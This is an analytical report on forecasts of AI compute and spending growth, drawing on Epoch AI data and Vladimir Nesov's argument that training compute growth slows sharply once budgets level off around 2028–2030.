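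The example in which OpenAI and Anthropic go from a fifth of the world's compute to four-fifths within five years, from Epoch AI, rests on a simple formula. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, so after *t* years their share is:

share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles every 2.4 years (ln(2) / ln(4/3)) and reaches 80% after 4.8 years. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, so growth at these rates has to end before then.

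The result is sensitive to both growth rates, and later data have changed one of them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, world compute capacity grew 2.6× in the most recent year measured, less than the 3× in the example. The capacity of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. The 2.5× rate fits the spending data, since capex growth of 1.7× a year multiplied by price-performance growth of 1.49× a year gives about 2.5×.

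OpenAI's plans suggest that the developers may slow down too. The company expected its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5× a year, down from 3×. With more efficient chips, its compute would grow about 3.3× a year.

| Starting share | Developers' growth | World's growth | Years to double | Years to 80% | Date of 80% |
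|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 | late 2030 |
| 15% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 5.8 | late 2031 |
| 20% | 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 | early 2029 |
| 20% | 3.3× | 2.6× | 2.9 | 5.8 | late 2031 |

Two companies are unlikely ever to hold 80% of the world's AI compute, because other users would pay to keep some of the chips. Several developers growing at once would also reach that share sooner than two would. If all five quadrupled their compute each year from a combined 38% while the world's total tripled, they would reach 80% in mid-2028. The squeeze on their growth will therefore probably begin by the late 2020s, and earlier if the world's total keeps growing by only about 2.6× a year.

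Once the developers use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow 4× a year only if the world total does too. Chips are getting cheaper, with price-performance improving 1.3× to 1.49× a year, so capex would have to grow 2.7× to 3.1× a year. Epoch AI takes $1 trillion as a possible starting point in 2027. Growth of 2.7× a year from there would bring capex to almost $20 trillion in 2030, about a seventh of world output. If capex only doubled each year, it would still reach $8 trillion, or about 6%. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

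### What chips and power allow by 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow, leaving aside whether anyone would be willing to pay for it.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
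| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Batches of data grow along with the model |

Together the limits allow the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that the trend projected for 2030.

These estimates depend on how much of the total supply one developer can use for a single run. For power, the researchers expected data centres in the US to grow from 40 gigawatts to about 90 by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. They assumed that the largest company would control a third of those 30 gigawatts and put up to 80% of its share into one run at the start of training. The run could then get up to 26% of the power for AI, or about 8 gigawatts.

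By the end of 2025, no developer was close to that level of concentration. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's running AI compute, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half of its compute for research and training. The consolidation in Epoch AI's later example would make up the difference. If OpenAI's compute grows 4× a year and the world's grows 2.6×, OpenAI will hold a third of the total by mid-2028.

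The forecasts of physical supply have held up well, and may have been cautious. Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow 30–100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so new compute would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The actual rate has been about 2.5×. The study's starting point for power was 3 gigawatts across all of North America's AI data centres at the end of 2023. Two years later OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about 3.3 gigawatts, and some analysts expected each of them to have 5 to 6 by the end of 2026. If other companies are growing at a similar rate, AI will use 30 gigawatts well before 2030.

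The compute of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. A 100-day training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 29 million H100-equivalents, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. If the doubling continued, a single site would reach that size in spring 2029.

Epoch AI wrote that the cluster for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. At late-2025 prices it would cost about $640 billion. If price-performance improves 1.3× to 1.49× a year, the cost would fall to $130–225 billion by the end of 2029. A 100-day run would use up $11–20 billion of the cluster's value.

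Chip factories and power companies could probably support a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP before 2030, but a leading developer could pay for it only by signing more contracts or by setting aside most of its other research for three months. Anthropic's signed contracts, for example, would give it about $21 billion of research compute over 100 days in the years up to 2030. The run would take between half and nearly all of that, even if Anthropic's suppliers charged only for the hardware's depreciation.

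### Extrapolations that end in absurdity

In 2024 Martens extrapolated the historical growth in training costs and projected that training a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which he did not find very plausible. He estimated that productivity would have to grow 3% a year across the advanced economies just to sustain the trend until 2030.

Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, extrapolated the growth in money that developers have raised. Capital was growing 2.2× a year at OpenAI, 3.5× at Anthropic and 3.3× at xAI. At these rates, the three companies would have a combined $860 trillion or so by July 2033, more than the world's total wealth of about $500 trillion. Heninger called the extrapolation reckless, and used it to argue that the trend cannot last until 2033 unless AI creates most of the wealth needed to sustain it.

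Heninger's trend reaches an absurd level in 2033, so it must break by then, but that is little help in predicting the next year or two. The trend would have taken Anthropic from about $30 billion of capital in September 2025 to about $135 billion by November 2026. Anthropic's share sales in May and November 2026 alone brought the total to at least $213 billion, far above the trend.

Martens's extrapolation was too high for individual training runs and too low for total AI spending. At growth of 2.4× a year from the $120 million he gives for Google's Gemini Ultra, a run would have cost $1.3 billion by September 2026, more than the highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra. He expected the worldwide cost of AI hardware to pass $1 trillion only by the mid-2030s, but Goldman Sachs estimates that cumulative AI investment since 2022 will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. Final training runs took a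 smaller share of the money than he expected, and serving customers and running experiments took far more.

### Which method has forecast better

The table compares forecasts that already have an outcome. It includes the payers' own plans and projections, because bottom-up estimates rely on them.

| Forecast | Method | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex, first quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI) | Trend | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion |
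| Largest run in August 2026, from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 (Epoch AI) | Trend | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic) | At least 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cost of the largest run, September 2026 (Martens) | Trend | $1.3 billion (arithmetic) | $0.5–1 billion, as far as outsiders know |
| Four companies' capex in 2026, as planned in January (Fitzgerald) | Payers' plans | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion, as planned in October |
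| Anthropic's revenue in 2027, base case (Heninger) | Payer's projection | $12 billion | $17 billion in one quarter of 2026 |

Extrapolation has forecast better over one or two years, particularly for total spending. The companies' own plans were too low. Anthropic's base case for a whole year's revenue was less than it earned in a single quarter more than a year earlier, so a ceiling based on that projection would have been several times too low. Extrapolation works best where many companies contribute, because one company's delay hardly changes the total. It works less well for the largest single run, because the record depends on the decisions of two or three developers and on which runs become public.

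Extrapolation has a worse record over longer periods. The 2012–2018 compute trend, for example, broke early. Bottom-up calculations correctly predicted that this trend would end, but were of little help in predicting when. The trends of the 2020s have lasted longer, but money has not yet become a binding limit on them, so neither method has been tested under that condition.

The two methods now give conflicting results mainly for the late 2020s. The cost of the largest cluster has grown about 2.5× a year and total AI investment 1.7×, so the largest cluster makes up a growing share of the total. The next table starts from a $25 billion cluster in 2026 and compares the cluster's cost with total investment on its historical trend and on Goldman's forecast, held at 1.4% of world output after 2028.

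| Year | Largest cluster | Investment on the 70% trend | Cluster's share | Investment on Goldman's forecast | Cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $1.0 trillion | 2.5% | $1.0 trillion | 2.5% |
| 2027 | $63 billion | $1.7 trillion | 4% | $1.5 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $156 billion | $2.9 trillion | 5% | $1.7 trillion | 9% |
| 2029 | $391 billion | $4.9 trillion | 8% | $1.8 trillion | 22% |
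| 2030 | $977 billion | $8.4 trillion | 12% | $1.9 trillion | 52% |

If both trends continue, the largest cluster would fit easily within total AI investment in 2030, but that investment would reach about 6% of world output. If investment levels off as Goldman expects, the largest cluster would need more than a fifth of all AI investment in 2029 and half of it in 2030. A developer could spread its purchases over two years, but this would delay the shortfall by less than a year.

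On the slower path, spending therefore reaches the limit around 2029 or 2030, about the same time as in the bottom-up calculation from Anthropic's contracts. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations assume that the cost of the largest run or cluster grows 2.5× a year. If that cost only doubles each year, the cluster reaches a fifth of Goldman's total in 2030 instead of 2029.

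## How fast training compute grows once spending levels off

Training compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising, because each year's chips do more computing per dollar. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, calculated in *Slowdown After 2028* how much slower that growth would be.

### From 3.55× to 1.4× a year

Nesov compared the systems that developers had used, or were building, for their largest training runs. His prices cover chips, servers and networks, but not buildings or power supply, and he assumed runs of 3.5 months at 40% utilisation. The price of GPT-4's cluster comes from Cottier and colleagues.

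| System | Chips | Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic (FLOP per second) | Price | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cluster, 2022 | about 24,000 A100 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | $0.8 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest clusters of 2024 | about 100,000 H100 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Site in Abilene, Texas, 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028, on trend | | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
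| 2030, on trend | | 1.6 × 10²³ (arithmetic) | $770 billion | 5 × 10²⁹ (arithmetic) |

The price of the largest system rose 2.35× a year between 2024 and 2026, and about as fast in the two years before. Meanwhile, better chips cut the price of each 10¹⁵ FLOP per second from about $45,000 to $22,000, an improvement of about 1.42× a year. Larger budgets and better chips together made the largest system about 160 times faster from 2022 to 2026, an increase of 3.55× a year.

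If budgets stop rising, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4× a year. It would then double every two years instead of every six or seven months. Nesov called a $140 billion system borderline plausible, but thought nobody would pay $770 billion in 2030 unless AI had become much more capable by then.

On this trend, the largest systems become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that gain at 1.4× a year takes:

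T = ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

That would take until about 2050, though the date depends heavily on how fast chips improve. At 1.49× a year, Epoch AI's estimate for recent chips, it would take 19 years, and at 1.3× it would take 29.

A company that also has to build the site needs more money. Nesov added about $15 billion for the buildings, power and cooling at Abilene, bringing the site's total cost to $40–45 billion (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*). If spending grows 2.35× a year, such a company would reach any given spending limit about seven months earlier.

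Nesov also doubted that a second 2,000-fold gain would improve models as much as the first, because developers would run short of text. In many large models, each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. This saves compute, but the most efficient training run then needs several times more text. Nesov estimated that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP could use 400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets held about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, but a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP could use 1,400 trillion tokens, which might mean repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times. If extra compute brings smaller improvements, investors have less reason to pay for it.

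### Objections to the 22 years

Most of the replies to *Slowdown After 2028* accept that growth will slow and dispute by how much. One commenter left money out and counted chips instead:

training compute = speed per unit of chip area × chip area produced worldwide × share of those chips in the run × run duration

For the next three years, the commenter expected chips to get 1.35× faster per unit of area each year, chip production to grow 1.65× and the largest run's share of the chips to grow 1.5×. If the length of training runs stayed constant, training compute would grow about 3.3× a year. But the share has to stop growing eventually, and production growth will slow once AI has used up the spare capacity in chip factories. The commenter guessed that in the long run production would grow 1.3× a year and chips would get 1.2× faster, so training compute would grow 1.56× a year. At that rate,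 a second 2,000-fold gain would take 17 years.

Nesov then reached almost the same rate by estimating how much spending would rise as large companies kept growing without a boom. The biggest projects of the dot-com era cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. A quarter of a century later, a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI companies grew similarly after the slowdown, their spending would rise about 1.1× a year. With cheaper chips, compute would then grow 1.54× a year, and the second 2,000-fold gain would come around 2045. Nesov also thought many AI companies could go bankrupt in the early 2030s, after which investment would grow faster from a lower level. The two estimates support each other only weakly, since both rest on guesses about the next twenty years.

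Cheaper chips could also speed up growth for a while, since a slump in demand might force Nvidia to cut its large margins. Nesov estimated that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of the price of a training system, so removing them would save 2.8 of the 22.5 years. A later reply put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data centre, which would save less than a year. The gain would come only once, and if it came before 2029, it would add to the earlier fast growth and make the later slowdown look sharper.

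A more pessimistic objection is that flat spending could slow the improvement of the chips themselves. Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, and each improvement has tended to need more research than the last, so if sales stopped growing, further gains might shrink to almost nothing. Nesov replied that price-performance had kept improving for decades even as the reasons for it changed, and that research from the boom years would take a long time to reach products. But he agreed that if improvement stopped, compute would grow even more slowly than he had calculated. At 1.2× a year, the second 2,000-fold gain would take about 42 years.

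### What the revenue of 2026 changes

The slowdown Nesov describes happens only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. When a commenter asked how much revenue that would require, Nesov compared AI companies with today's technology giants, which earn on the order of $100 billion a year by selling something mildly useful to everyone in the world. He reasoned that the winning AI companies might stay at that level for a while if their models did not get much better, but could compete for a share of the world's wages if the models did.

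Revenue is approaching $100 billion much sooner than 2029. OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye. Another quarter of 47% growth would take Anthropic alone from $68 billion to about $100 billion a year by the end of 2026. The models have also improved a great deal since Nesov wrote, so his condition for a stall at that level no longer holds.

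The 2028 system now looks affordable. Nesov estimates that a gigawatt of computing costs about $12 billion a year to use. His $140 billion system would need about 5 gigawatts, so it would cost roughly $60 billion a year, half of Anthropic's average yearly commitments between October 2027 and the end of 2030. The 2028 date is less certain than the funding, because Nesov noted in the 2025 thread that too few companies were talking about sites of that size. He thought 2 gigawatts was more likely for 2028, with 5-gigawatt sites for a single developer following between 2029 and 2031.

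The $770 billion system is much harder to pay for. If its yearly cost were the same share of its price, a developer would pay about $330 billion a year to use it. If the developer spent 58% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, and used half of that compute for this one system, it would need revenue of about $1.1 trillion in 2030. To reach that, Anthropic would have to double its sales every year from late 2026. That is much slower than its recent growth, but You and Bye point out that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. The system would also take about two-fifths of the world's AI investment in 2030 if that investment levels off as Goldman Sachs forecasts.

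Even after the revenue of 2026, Nesov doubted that the fast growth would last. In a September 2026 post, he estimated that developers could build and serve models with about 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and that they would reach 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. The first tenfold increase took one year, and he expects the next to take two years and the one after that to take four. These figures are only a rough guide to training compute, because model size also depends on the memory of the chips that serve the model.

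In another post, Nesov estimates that the models of 2026 take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, using 300 megawatts, and those of 2031 about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, using 10 gigawatts. That is growth of 2.9× a year, much closer to the old trend than to 1.4×. The 2031 figure is still close to the 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP implied by his 2025 calculation, in which a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 is followed by three years of growth at 1.4×. Growth is faster mostly because the starting point is lower. His estimate for 2026 is a quarter of the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the earlier calculation, partly because a site that opens in 2026 trains models that developers release later.

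### What a level budget still buys

A company that spends the same amount on chips every year still owns more of them each year, because most of the older ones keep working. For the same reason, Epoch AI expects the industry's stock of compute to grow for years after capex levels off.

The table shows how the world's AI compute would grow if AI spending rose 70% in 2026 and then stayed at that level. It starts from Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 13 million of which were added that year, when the stock tripled. In this scenario, each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as it did the year before, and no chips are retired.

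| Year | Added (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at year end (million) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 29 | 49 | 2.5× |
| 2027 | 38 | 88 | 1.8× |
| 2028 | 50 | 138 | 1.6× |
| 2029 | 65 | 202 | 1.5× |
| 2030 | 84 | 286 | 1.4× |
| 2031 | 109 | 396 | 1.4× |

Five years of flat spending after 2026 would increase the stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, eightfold. Growth would slow gradually because about 60% of the stock at the end of 2026 would be less than a year old, so another year of the same spending on better chips would add almost as much computing power again. In the long run, the stock would grow 1.3× a year, the rate at which chips improve. Retiring old chips would make little difference at first. If owners scrapped everything they had bought by the end of 2026, they would still have 346 million H100-equivalents in 2031, seven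 times the 2026 stock.

Owners could also save money by reusing buildings. Nesov expected that a single AI company could sustain a $200 billion project every two years, with $60 billion going to buildings, power and cooling. These last much longer than chips, so a company that stopped expanding its sites could put new chips into old buildings and spend most of the $60 billion on hardware. It would have to remove the old chips first, though, so it could not get the full benefit of both keeping more chips and reusing buildings.

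A developer that kept the same share of the world's chips would have eight times as much compute by 2031. It could also enlarge its biggest run by taking compute from other research. A 100-day run on all of a developer's research chips would use 27% of a year's research compute. A developer that uses 10% of its research compute for final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, could therefore make its run at most 2.7 times as large without lengthening it.

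Making a training run 2.7 times larger saves about nine months of waiting when compute grows 3.55× a year, and about three years when it grows 1.4× a year. Developers would therefore have a stronger reason to move compute from experiments to final runs once spending levelled off, although they would lose experiments that help them train the next model more efficiently.

### Three paths for one cluster

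The next table shows the compute of the largest run, assuming the developer trains each new model on a newly bought cluster and uses its older chips for other work. All three paths start from a $25 billion cluster in 2026. Price-performance improves 1.4× a year, and run length and utilisation stay the same. Each cell shows compute as a multiple of the 2026 run, with the cluster's price in brackets.

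| Year | Spending grows 2.35× a year | Spending grows 1.3× a year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 ($25 billion) | 1 ($25 billion) | 1 ($25 billion) |
| 2027 | 3.3 ($59 billion) | 1.8 ($33 billion) | 1.4 ($25 billion) |
| 2028 | 11 ($138 billion) | 3.3 ($42 billion) | 2.0 ($25 billion) |
| 2029 | 36 ($324 billion) | 6.0 ($55 billion) | 2.7 ($25 billion) |
| 2030 | 117 ($762 billion) | 11 ($71 billion) | 3.8 ($25 billion) |
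| 2031 | 385 ($1.8 trillion) | 20 ($93 billion) | 5.4 ($25 billion) |

If the 2026 cluster can train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the 2031 runs would use 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP on the old trend, 8 × 10²⁸ if spending grows 1.3× a year, and 2 × 10²⁸ if spending stays flat. Growth of 1.3× a year therefore leads to almost four times as much compute as flat spending, but only a nineteenth of what the old trend would provide. Even a healthy AI industry would fall far behind the trend if its spending grew at an ordinary pace.

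The 1.3× path is realistic for total AI investment, since Goldman Sachs's forecast implies about that rate between 2026 and 2028. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts growth between this path and the old trend. If the value of OpenAI's compute rises from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035, it grows about 1.5× a year on average. With price-performance improving 1.4× a year, the amount of compute would grow 2.1× a year, or about 44-fold over five years. These figures cover all the compute OpenAI uses, so its largest training run could grow faster or slower.

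Developers would probably do better than the flat path in the first few years. Lengthening runs from 100 days to the longest worthwhile length would raise the flat path's 5.4-fold gain to about 14-fold. Lower-precision arithmetic could also help. Nesov reports that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 3.5 times as fast as its Blackwell chips in 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit. He takes this as a sign that developers can now train their largest models reliably in 8-bit. Measuring progress in 16-bit arithmetic would miss a gain of about 2.2 times. However, developers can make the switch to 8-bit only once, and some have probably made it already.

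### The delay before AI progress slows

AI progress would slow some time after spending did. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use a much larger cluster, including how to find enough data and keep the run stable, so they would still be getting better at using the compute they already had. They would also keep finding better algorithms for some time, even without more compute for experiments. If companies stopped adding compute and staff, the commenter thought, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

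Nesov expects models to keep improving after spending levels off, but more slowly. In his view, models improve roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to build them, so they improve at a steady pace while compute grows exponentially. If compute takes more than three times as long to double, models improve less than a third as fast. A reply to his post objected that the economic value of each improvement grows exponentially. If that is right, even slow technical progress could raise revenue enough to make spending grow again.

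Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing compute. The usual way to account for them is to multiply training compute by an efficiency factor that grows every year, so a later model trained with the same number of operations counts as larger. Nesov thinks this overstates long-run progress, because many algorithmic gains help only the models of their time and lose their value a few years later, while improvements in price-performance keep accumulating. Another LessWrong user disagreed, arguing that the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and reinforcement learning for reasoning still help at larger scales. The disagreement matters most if spending stays flat. If algorithms kept making training three times more efficient every year, as Epoch AI assumes in its estimate of the longest worthwhile run, five years would bring a 243-fold gain, far more than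 the 5.4-fold gain from cheaper chips. But developers find new algorithms by running experiments, and flat spending would also slow growth in the compute available for those experiments.
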